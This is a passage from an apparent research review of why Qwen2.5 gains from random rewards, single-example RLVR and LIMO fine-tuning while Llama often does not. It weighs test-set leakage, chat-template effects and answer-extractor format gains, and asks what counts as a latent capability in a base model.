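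Llama can learn from very weak supervision after suitable mid-training. The 52 billion tokens of mathematics weren't enough by themselves, even though they made up nearly all of the additional training. Adding the full reasoning for 43,500 problems, only about 1 billion tokens, let Llama learn in two of the three settings.

This seems to conflict with OctoThinker, in which 20 billion tokens of good mathematical web text were enough for a clear gain. Learning from correct rewards on thousands of problems, as in OctoThinker, may require less of the model. SFT on final solutions may also have cancelled part of the benefit of the mathematical text, much as short solutions had made Mistral-Small-24B less likely to check its work. Rahman and colleagues didn't test that text without SFT, because the plain Llama model doesn't reliably follow the required answer format.

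The Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct results are also somewhat inconsistent. The model gained 10.8 points from training on eight problems in the first experiment, but in the later comparison its scores stayed flat or fell under all three kinds of weak supervision. The difference may be partly due to the longer answers allowed in the later runs. The set-up evidently has a large effect on how badly a Llama model appears to do without reasoning-heavy mid-training.

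The successful Llama model learned from eight problems only after training on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and 43,500 worked solutions. Counting that preparation, the amount of data wasn't small. Much the same is probably true of Qwen2.5, for which Alibaba did the preparation.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues tested random rewards on their mid-trained Llama models. The closest evidence comes from DeepSeek's distilled Llama-3.1-8B, which one team found improved under coin-flip rewards, while another team found that the plain model did not. The OctoThinker models are public, so researchers could train all three branches with the five rewards from *Spurious Rewards*. If random rewards helped the Long branch but not the original Llama, we would know that mid-training can make Llama improve under random rewards, as Qwen does.

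## How much of Qwen's gain comes from leaked test problems and answer format?

Qwen2.5 had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems before these studies fine-tuned it, which helps explain its high scores on older tests. But the gain from random rewards seems to come from overcoming the effect of the chat template, a fixed set of markers and instructions that researchers usually wrap around each question. The template lowers Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by about 20 points. Without the template, the model does about as well before random-reward training as it does with the template after 300 steps of it. LIMO's result is harder to attribute to leaked problems or answer format, because LIMO started from an instruction-tuned model and also gained a lot on recent problems.

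### Completing a problem from its first part

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues looked for leaked problems by cutting test problems short and letting a model continue the text. Mathematical skill alone doesn't enable a model to reproduce the rest of a problem it hasn't seen.

One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. From the same prompt, Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question, about the divisors of n, and answered that one.

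These are the shares of problems that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two newest tests serve as a control for guessing. When the models saw 80% of each problem instead of 60%, all three completed 4% or 5% of LiveMathBench problems, so a model can sometimes guess the last few words of a problem it has never seen. At 60%, guessing never worked on the new tests, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems.

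A model could remember a question without remembering its answer, so Wu and colleagues also checked whether each continuation contained the right answer. Given only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% of MATH-500 right, compared with 72.2% when given the complete problems. On AIME 2024, it got four of the 30 problems right whether it was given the complete text or only the first 40%. On AIME 2025, it got five right from the complete text and none from the first 60%. These results are hard to explain unless the model remembered some of the MATH-500 and AIME 2024 problems.

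We can learn little about the plain Llama model from the same comparison. It got only 2.4% of MATH-500 right from partial problems and 1.6% from complete ones, presumably because it often carried on with other text instead of answering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison. It got 43.6% right from complete problems and 15.0% from the first 60% of each problem, so either some answers can be guessed from part of the question or this Llama has memorised a few problems too. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters of its score when the problems were cut short, compared with about a third for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

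A low completion rate doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-8B-Base, from Alibaba's next generation of models, completed 32.0% of them, but the version with further training as an assistant completed only 5.8%. That training probably left the memorized text intact but made the model less likely to continue a question. The rate also rises with model size, from 21.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.6% for Qwen3-14B-Base, so larger Qwen2.5 models may well have memorized more of the test than the 7-billion-parameter ones.

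Wu and colleagues suspect the problems came from public web pages, such as GitHub repositories that store test problems with their solutions. Such pages are hard to filter out of trillions of tokens, so the leak may have been accidental.

A model that remembers a problem may also be able to solve it. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. A model that had memorised only the answers would have repeated the old ones. Qwen seems more likely to have learned methods, along with some of the answers, from the solutions in its training data.

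### Arithmetic that no model has seen

To remove memory as a factor, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems at random. They call the result RandomCalculation. Each problem combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. There are 20 sets of 1,000 problems, and the number of steps rises from 1 in the first set to 20 in the last. One of the five-step problems is

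45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592.

Answers with this many decimals make the usual reward impractical. A model would almost never match the answer exactly, so nearly every reward would be zero and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. The team therefore used a graded reward. If the model answers a and the right answer is b, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

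where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first penalty depends on the absolute error and the second on the error relative to the size of the answer. In the example, an answer of 8586 would earn 0.9998. An answer of 8600 would lose the whole first half but almost none of the second, and so earn just under 0.5. An answer of 0 would earn almost nothing.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 from each set for training and the other 300 for testing. With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the best reward the untrained model achieved in 16 attempts per problem. Random rewards and rewards for the model's own common wrong answers made training unstable. They produced at most small gains on the five-step problems, which the team attributes to learning the answer format, and the gains faded on the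 ten-step problems. Performance collapsed when the team inverted the reward so that better answers earned less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only with correct rewards, and it never reached its own best-of-16 level.

### Does this rule out mathematical strength?

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for Qwen's gains on MATH-500. Qwen may have memorized the problems, or it may be so strong at mathematics that even noisy training helps it. They reasoned that if strength were the cause, random rewards should also help on the new problems in RandomCalculation. Random rewards didn't help there, so they concluded that the results rule out strength and point to leaked problems. This conclusion is too firm, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in many ways besides being new.

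Competition problems can be solved in different ways, and under random rewards Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained mostly by switching to Python. But writing a long calculation in Python only restates the expression, and without an interpreter the model still has to do the same arithmetic. So if random rewards work by strengthening a good habit, we would also expect them to do little on RandomCalculation.

The training also differed. In the MATH-500 experiments, the model trained on competition problems from DeepScaleR with rewards of 0 or 1. On RandomCalculation, correct rewards were graded by how close the model's answer was, while random rewards were still 0 or 1 with equal probability. The team also measured RandomCalculation results by the graded score instead of accuracy, so the gap between correct and random rewards there is not comparable with the gap on MATH-500.

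A more direct test would be to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on RandomCalculation with random rewards and measure its score on MATH-500. If random rewards help a model recall memorised answers, the score should rise even though the training problems were new. Training on competition problems and testing on new ones of similar difficulty would be just as informative.

Wu and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence for recall, both weaker than the partial-problem test. They used ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, to compare the model's solutions before and after random-reward training. The overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. But a long calculation contains many intermediate numbers, and one early slip changes most of those that follow, so we would expect lower overlap there anyway.

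They also found that Qwen gives high probability to the digits in its MATH-500 answers and less to those in its ten-step calculations. They connect this to clipping, which favours tokens that are already very likely. They argue that the model is confident of the right answers because it has memorised them, and that random rewards lead it to produce them once it has learned the answer format. But a model can also be confident of a number because it has just worked it out. Testing Qwen on new problems that it finds easy would distinguish between the two explanations.

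This account uses the same clipping bias as Shao and colleagues, so leaked problems and clipping aren't really rival explanations, although *Checking the Checkers* lists them that way. Clipping is meant to explain how training changes the model, and leakage is meant to explain what that change brings out.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* gives direct evidence that random rewards can help on new problems. Its problems were newly generated, so OLMo 2 can't have memorised the answers, yet a few runs improved by more than 40 points. The type of problem may still have been familiar, because the model had just begun mid-training on text chosen partly for such tasks.

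Random rewards are not a reliable way to detect contamination. The OLMo 2 runs show that they can raise a model's score for reasons other than having seen the test. A flat score doesn't prove that the test is clean either, since Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems in the partial-problem test but showed no clear gain from random rewards. For a model with open training data, searching that data for the test problems is more reliable.

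Chen, Li and colleagues make a different argument against leakage. DeepScaleR draws its problems from AMC, AIME and two other collections, and Alibaba lists none of them as a source for Qwen2.5-Math, so they infer that their training data isn't contaminated. Alibaba's list is evidently incomplete, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 42.2% of Wu and colleagues' AMC problems when given the first 60% of each. The argument also covers only the problems Chen, Li and colleagues trained on. A leaked test can inflate scores whatever the model trains on, and their main test was also MATH-500.

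### Exams newer than the models

Shao and colleagues report results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. On AIME 2024, training with correct rewards raised the score by 15.3 points, while format, incorrect and random rewards each raised it by about 10. On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear lead over the others, which added at most 4.5 points.

We would expect smaller gains on AIME 2025 if weak rewards mainly helped the model recall old problems, but the 2025 exam also seems to be harder for these models. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.4% on AIME 2024 and 0.4% on AIME 2025 over 16 attempts at each problem. The plain Llama model could not complete any problem from either exam after seeing the first 60%, so memory probably isn't the main reason for Llama's drop. If AIME 2025 is also harder for Qwen, its smaller gains there may partly reflect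 difficulty. With 30 problems in each exam, these data can't separate the effect of recall from that of difficulty.

The lead of correct rewards over weaker ones on AIME 2025 is more informative. All the runs used the same starting model, prompt and new exam, so neither memory nor difficulty can easily explain the gap. It suggests that correct rewards improve something that carries over to new problems, while weaker rewards do this much less, if at all.

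### What the chat template does to Qwen

A chat template marks where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's reply should start. Alibaba's template for Qwen2.5-Math also asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Instruction-tuned models have been trained on text in this form. A model that has only been pre-trained may not have been, and its score can depend heavily on the template.

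In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues gave several base models 500 questions from the MATH training set and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template, while Qwen2.5 models answered every time without one. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5 on questions joined directly to their answers, so a bare question resembles its training data more than a templated one does. This fits Alibaba's statement that the maths data includes question-and-answer pairs.

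The effect on accuracy is very large. The untrained scores in this table come from Liu and colleagues, except for the placeholder text (Shao and colleagues) and the second bare-problem score (Wu and colleagues). The trained scores come from Shao and colleagues, who used Alibaba's template:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained, with the template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.0% |
| Untrained, with Alibaba's template | 50.6% |
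| Untrained, with four solved examples | 61.6% |
| Untrained, with placeholder Latin text | 68.8% |
| Untrained, with the problem alone | 69.0% |
| Untrained, with the problem alone (second measurement) | 72.2% |
| After 300 steps of random rewards | 70.8% |
| After 300 steps of incorrect rewards | 73.5% |
| After 300 steps of correct rewards | 78.5% |

Leaving out the template raises the score about as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. If we take 72.2% as the starting point, correct rewards added about 6 points instead of 29, incorrect rewards about 1, and random rewards nothing. These differences are approximate, because the three teams' set-ups differ and the trained models might also score higher with a better prompt. But they make it hard to treat the 21.4 points from random rewards as an improvement in mathematics.

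This also explains how meaningless placeholder text can help. The text contains no hints, but it may disrupt the template's effect enough for the model to go back to its usual way of answering.

Liu and colleagues then showed that reinforcement learning can undo the damage from a bad template. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with correct rewards and a modified form of GRPO, using three different prompts. Its average score on five mathematics tests started at 7.9% with the DeepSeek template, 24.2% with Alibaba's and 33.1% with no template. With a suitable set of training problems, all three versions ended at around 40%. So the same final ability could appear as a gain of about 32, 16 or 7 points, depending only on the prompt used for the first measurement.

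Which training problems worked best also depended on the template. With the poorly matched DeepSeek template, the model needed a broad set of problems to reach its best accuracy. With Alibaba's template, the best result came from training on GSM8K's grade-school problems, which nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. Easy arithmetic can hardly have taught the model competition mathematics. If training mostly needs to restore a way of answering that the model already has, a few problems, or even one, may be enough. This would help explain why one-example training works so well on Qwen2.5-Math.

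Wu and colleagues measured the template's effect on several other models too. These are their MATH-500 scores before any reinforcement learning of their own:

| Model | With chat template | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.8% | 43.6% |

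The two models that lose more than 20 points to the template also gained a lot from weak or spurious rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments. The two instruction-tuned Qwen models lose almost nothing and hardly improved. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct loses about 5 points and improved only with informative rewards. The size of the template loss seems to predict these gains better than model family does, since it separates Qwen models from one another. It isn't a perfect predictor, because Qwen2.5-7B loses a lot to the template and random rewards still brought it no clear gain.

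The template explanation and the Python explanation may describe the same change. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python more often without the template, then random rewards and a bare prompt may both raise its score by increasing its use of Python. Counting the answers that contain Python under each prompt would be an easy way to check whether it does write more without the template.

The template clearly interferes with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's recall of memorised answers, but it also seems to suppress the model's mathematical ability in general. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model found the right answer 53.6% of the time without the template and 20.2% with it. Removing the template also raised its average score over 16 attempts on new tests, from 3.5% to 6.9% on AIME 2025 and from 5.8% to 9.5% on LiveMathBench. These gains are small in points, but both scores rose by more than half,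 compared with two fifths on the full MATH-500 problems.

Leaving out the template added 6.9 points on AIME 2024 and 3.3 points on AIME 2025, gains close to those from the spurious rewards.

### Where the grader looks for an answer

A model can also gain points by changing only the format of its answers. Most tests use an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in the model's text. If the extractor reads only boxed answers, a model that learns to box its answers will score higher even if they are no better.

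*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much answer format affects the scores of models that had already gone through RLVR on mathematics. One question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the correct answer is B, and the version trained by Zeng and colleagues put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers marked only the trained model correct. On 500 such science questions, the gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points with that extractor. It was 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored with an extractor that also reads answers stated in the text.

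The difference, 20.8 points, is what Lyu calls the format gain. In general,

format share = (reported gain − gain with the second extractor) / reported gain,

which is 68% in this case. Lyu applied the formula to three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, using four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models before and after training. The extractors, copied from public code, reported an average gain of 22.5 points, while the second extractor found 4.0. Pooled over 46 comparisons, the format share was 82%. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the share was 77%, so the result doesn't depend only on Lyu's own extractor.

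This is a serious problem for claims that training on mathematics improves performance in other subjects, but it does not explain Qwen's gains on MATH-500. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the models boxed about 96% of the answers that the second extractor could read, both before and after training, and the format gain for extractors that read only the box was close to zero. Both of Lyu's prompts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B included a request to box the answer, and so did the template that Shao and colleagues used.

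That is consistent with the large gains from learning the format in the format-reward and one-example experiments, because "format" has a broader meaning in those studies. Training a model to produce a boxed answer can also teach it to finish its solution, stop repeating itself or give an answer at all. Lyu counts a gain as format only when the model had already stated the answer somewhere else.

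One of Lyu's pilot experiments shows how much this distinction matters. With a different prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stated no readable answer in 45% of its responses to a general-knowledge test. The trained model stated one more often, and the second extractor counted this as a real gain. The format share therefore fell to 31%, compared with 88% and 86% for the same models and test with the two main prompts. But most of the remaining gain in the pilot came from stating an answer more often, since the two models were about equally accurate when both stated one, at 55.8% and 56.7%.

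The 82% figure also comes from a narrow set of comparisons. Qwen models account for nearly all of the pooled gain, and most of it was measured with extractors that read the box first. In comparisons using an Alibaba extractor that also reads letters in the text, the format share was 56%. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained by another method, the share was only 2%, with a wide margin of error, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. A trial with Llama-3.1-8B failed because the second extractor couldn't read the models' answers reliably, so we don't know whether the format gain is larger for Qwen than for Llama.

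### Could leakage explain LIMO's results?

The template can't explain much of LIMO's gain. Ye and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models that Wu and colleagues tested score about the same with and without the template. The location of the answer probably isn't the cause either. The model already scored 79.4% on MATH-500 before the new training, so it must usually have stated its answers in a form the grader could read.

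Leaked problems are a more plausible concern. The smaller Qwen2.5 models have memorised parts of MATH-500 and AMC, and a 32-billion-parameter model has probably memorised more. Training on LIMO's long solutions teaches a model to write at length, which may give it more chances to recall a problem's solution or recognise a familiar answer. Ye and colleagues searched their training set for test problems, but this couldn't rule out leaks in Qwen's pre-training data, and it could also miss reworded or translated copies.

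But leakage also affects the score before fine-tuning. If Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already recall many MATH-500 answers, its starting score was too high, and LIMO may even have helped by more than the measured 16.2 points. Leaked answers can explain a gain only if the model could not recall them before fine-tuning but could afterwards.

On AIME 2024, the model gained 46.8 points, or about 14 problems. When given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete six of the 30 problems. A larger model might complete more, but it is implausible that memorization explains the whole gain.

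The strongest evidence against leakage comes from the 2024 Chinese high-school league, where the score rose by 56.9 points, more than on AIME 2024 or MATH-500. The exam dates from the same year as Qwen2.5, so its problems and solutions had little time to spread across the web and into Qwen2.5's training text. The models that wrote the LIMO solutions came later and could have seen the exam, but they were solving other problems, so they had little opportunity to pass its answers on. Some of the LIMO training problems came from Chinese school and university papers, so familiarity with the style of Chinese exams may have helped even without knowledge of the answers.

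AIME 2025 is newer still. When Huang and Guo trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the LIMO data, it scored 40.0% on that exam, compared with 61.0% on AIME 2024. The difference could come from leaked 2024 problems, a harder exam, or chance. We can't calculate the gain on AIME 2025 without the same model's score before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only two of the 30 problems in Wu and colleagues' tests, and a 32-billion-parameter model would start higher, though probably well short of 40%.

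Researchers could run the partial-problem test on Qwen2.5-32B to see which of these benchmarks it remembers, then calculate LIMO's gain separately for problems the model can complete and problems it can't. If the gain were about the same in both groups, leaked problems would not be the reason for it.

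## What do these results show about capabilities hidden in a base model?

Qwen2.5 could do much better at mathematics than its usual scores suggested, but its improvement doesn't prove that fine-tuning uncovered a hidden ability to reason. When the training was least informative, as with random rewards, most of the gain seems to come from changes in how the model writes its answers. LIMO's gain looks most like better reasoning, and its examples also gave the model far more to learn from. The failures on Llama are poor evidence of what Llama can't do, since several Llama models improved once researchers changed the training.

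### The argument for latent capability

A latent capability is an ability that a model has before fine-tuning but doesn't show under ordinary prompting. The argument that less-is-more results reveal such capabilities has three premises:

1. The training carried too little information to teach the skill.
2. After the training, the model showed the skill.
3. If a model shows a skill that its training was too thin to teach, it had the skill before the training.

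Together, they imply that the model already had the skill.

The first premise clearly holds for random rewards, because a coin flip carries no information about which answers are right. Correct rewards carry some, but Morris and colleagues point out that when every reward is 0 or 1, k sampled answers to a problem provide at most k bits of useful information. The main runs in *Spurious Rewards* used about 307,000 answers, so correct rewards could have conveyed at most about 38 kilobytes. Training on a single problem conveys much less, because every reward depends on the same known answer. When Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters, everything the model learned had to fit into 26 bytes.

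The premise is much weaker for LIMO. Its 817 worked solutions could contain up to 13 million tokens. That is tiny compared with the pre-training data, but a person could learn a lot of mathematics from 800 long solutions to hard problems.

A model can also learn a lot from little outside information. Go programs have reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves, given only the rules. A model in RLVR also practises on its own attempts, so correct rewards might help it build a skill that neither the problems nor the answers contain. This objection doesn't apply to random rewards, because practice can't reliably improve a skill when the feedback is noise.

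The second premise is that a higher score reflects a skill. Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and its MATH-500 score from 64.6% to 74.6%. But Wu and colleagues measured 72.2% on MATH-500 for the same model without further training. From that starting point, the gain would be 2.4 points.

The third premise leaves out a middle case, in which the model has the parts of a skill but can't yet combine them reliably. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right 70% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem more than a third of the time. It would be odd to say either that the model could already solve the problem or that the training taught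 it something entirely new.

### What the comparison with Llama adds

If the same fine-tuning works on Qwen and fails on Llama, the fine-tuning can't be sufficient by itself. If the settings suit both models equally well, the difference must come from the base models. This supports the claim that the result depends on something Qwen2.5 gained from its earlier training. It also counts against the LIMO hypothesis as a claim about foundation models in general.

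But Qwen2.5 may have been better prepared than Llama to learn from a few examples, without already having the skill they taught. Suppose a physicist and a historian take the same one-day statistics course, and afterwards only the physicist can run a regression. Her background clearly mattered, but she may not have been able to run one the day before.

Comparing the model families can't distinguish between these possibilities. To do that, researchers have to test the base model itself, either with better prompts or with many more attempts at each problem.

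### Skill, habit, format or memory?

Even if Qwen2.5 did have something useful before fine-tuning, it could have been any of four things. Each of them leads us to expect different results:

| What the base model had | What we would expect | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| A reasoning skill | gains on new problems | LIMO added 56.9 points on the 2024 Chinese league; random rewards added at most 4.5 on AIME 2025 |
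| A useful habit | a similar gain when a prompt forces the habit | an opening sentence about Python added 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| A preferred format | a similar gain from a prompt in that format | removing the chat template added about 20 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Remembered answers | larger gains on old public tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60% |

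More than one of these explanations can be true. A model may need the right format to use a good habit, and the habit may help it recall a solution it has seen. Still, the gain from random rewards fits habit and format best, while LIMO's gain fits a reasoning skill better.

This is a problem for the argument that fine-tuning reveals capabilities the base model already had. That argument depends on a single experiment in which the training teaches the model very little and the model then shows a real skill. Random rewards teach very little, but the improvement they produce probably isn't a real skill. LIMO may show a real skill, but its long training solutions could have taught the model part of it.

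### How Shao and colleagues changed their interpretation

In June 2025, Shao and colleagues said their results supported an increasingly popular hypothesis that RLVR, at least with the computing budgets of open-source projects, doesn't teach new reasoning capabilities but "triggers latent ones already present in the base model". Smaller models benefited less from random rewards, and the researchers suggested that this may be because larger models retain more knowledge from pre-training for the rewards to elicit.

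In their ICML 2026 paper, Shao and colleagues instead warn that gains from random rewards aren't necessarily improvements in capability. In a summary for general readers, they explain that strengthening a habit can raise test scores without teaching the model new reasoning skills.

The two statements are compatible. Bringing out an ability the model already had doesn't improve its capabilities, and the 2026 abstract still begins with the claim that RLVR can "elicit strong mathematical reasoning". But the statements could lead readers to interpret a high score after training differently. A reader of the 2025 version might conclude that Qwen is better at reasoning than anyone had thought, while the 2026 version suggests that the score may reflect a quirk of one model family and prove little about the training method.

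The chat-template results suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was better than its starting score indicated, but that random rewards added little that a better prompt couldn't.

Neither version fully applies the hypothesis to correct rewards, which Shao and colleagues believe also teach the model something new. If they are right, the random-reward results show only that part of the usual gain doesn't depend on the model learning something new.

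### What does it take to have a capability?

Whether a base model had a skill before fine-tuning depends on what counts as having one. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts the philosophical idea that a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. On this account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions (such as a suitable prompt), it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task.

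They propose a test based on changes to the input, without assuming that models literally try. If a model is really adding when it answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". A model told to answer 57 to everything would also get the original question right, but it would still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24.

The account also excludes memorised answers as evidence of a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries only because he has seen these particular vases before, with their labels. His perfect record is not evidence that he can detect forgeries.

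By this standard, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had substantial mathematical ability before any reinforcement learning. It scores about 70% on MATH-500 when given each problem without a template, and it passes the first part of the test because it can still solve problems after their numbers are changed. Some of its correct answers on MATH-500 must come from memory, and its use of Python depended partly on wording that should be irrelevant. But the ability was hardly hidden, since anyone could have found it by leaving out the template.

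Harding and Sharadin's account is less helpful when only fine-tuning brings out the skill. They treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success doesn't directly show what the original could do. They accept it as indirect evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. The evidence is indirect because the original model may have lacked the skill but been quick to learn it.

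### Is there a line between eliciting and conferring?

To see where eliciting an existing ability might become conferring a new one, we can order the main interventions roughly by size:

| Intervention | Base model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One problem and its answer, used for RLVR | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6% |
| 817 worked solutions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 57.1% |
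| 1,000 solutions by Claude, then reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B | at least matched Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown |
| 8.3 million tokens of rewritten web text, then reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B | about level with Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown |
| 220 billion tokens of mid-training, then reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B | about level with Qwen2.5-3B in mathematics |

There is no obvious amount of data at which training stops eliciting an ability and starts conferring one, though it seems natural to say that the single problem elicited an ability and the 220 billion tokens conferred one. Even ranking the datasets by size depends on the unit, since LIMO's 817 solutions may contain more tokens than the web text, which has 8.3 million. And 220 billion tokens is only about 1% of the 18 trillion on which Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5, so even this mid-training might count as light if "light"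 means small compared with pre-training.

Counting all fine-tuning as elicitation doesn't solve the problem, because the word would then lose its meaning. With enough training, a network with random weights can learn anything that other networks of its kind can learn. If all training only elicited abilities, the random network would already have all of them. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one from its weights, so on their account too, the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching it can only be one of degree.

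*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers a way to measure the degree. It defines the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches performance δ on T using θ.

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or trained parameters, so all the usual ways of adapting a model can be measured in bits. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pre-trained model but only a short one with it.

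The team tested this on OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, a small open model, but not on Qwen or Llama. Before adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 72.2%. One of roughly 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. Part of the first gain may again come from getting the model to answer in a suitable form.

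The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of the model's own weights, so it is hard to call this elicitation. The measure also distinguishes a random network from a pre-trained one. The best score any program achieved with a randomly initialised 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pre-trained version.

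These results suggest that whether a capability was elicited from the base model or added to it often has no single answer, even for one model and one task. A program of a few hundred bytes may be enough for most of the score, while the last few points need far more. The paper therefore reports the whole trade-off between program length and performance rather than setting a cut-off for what counts as superficial.

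However, program length doesn't measure how much training it takes to find the program, so a skill that takes very little information to unlock can still take a lot of training. The 26-byte update to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be part of a very short program, but Morris and colleagues used about 90,000 graded answers in a single training run.

The content of the training may be a better guide than its size to whether a skill was already in the base model. Random rewards contain no mathematics, and a single correct answer contains almost none, so a skill that appears after either probably came mostly from the base model. The LIMO solutions and Claude's Countdown solutions demonstrate methods that the models later used, so they may have taught the models those methods. But content doesn't clearly separate existing skills from new ones either, because a model that practises with correct rewards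 can discover methods that nobody demonstrated.

### Giving the base model more attempts

A more direct way to look for hidden abilities is to let the base model try each problem many times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, comparing pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) before and after RLVR with correct rewards. They reasoned that if RLVR gives a model new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model even when both get many attempts.

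With one attempt per problem, the trained models were ahead, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RLVR, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

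Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but tends to narrow the range of problems it can solve. They found a different effect when DeepSeek distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training it on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The distilled model did better than the original at every number of attempts. This supports the distinction between training on demonstrations and training that only grades the model's own answers.

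Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern as Qwen. It too has hidden abilities, in the sense that with enough attempts it solves problems it usually gets wrong. The two families may differ mainly in how often correct answers appear. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a GRPO group of 16 answers has a 56% chance of including a correct one. At 0.1%, the chance is below 2%, so nearly every group has no correct answer for GRPO to reinforce. A small difference in the base models' accuracy could therefore become a large difference after training.

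#### Do lucky guesses count?

Critics object that a correct final answer doesn't prove that the model solved the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, but 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. At large k, pass@k can thus be high even for a model that only guesses.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the solutions to problems that the models got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case for the base model. The AIME result is reassuring, but the sample is very small. They found the same pattern in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

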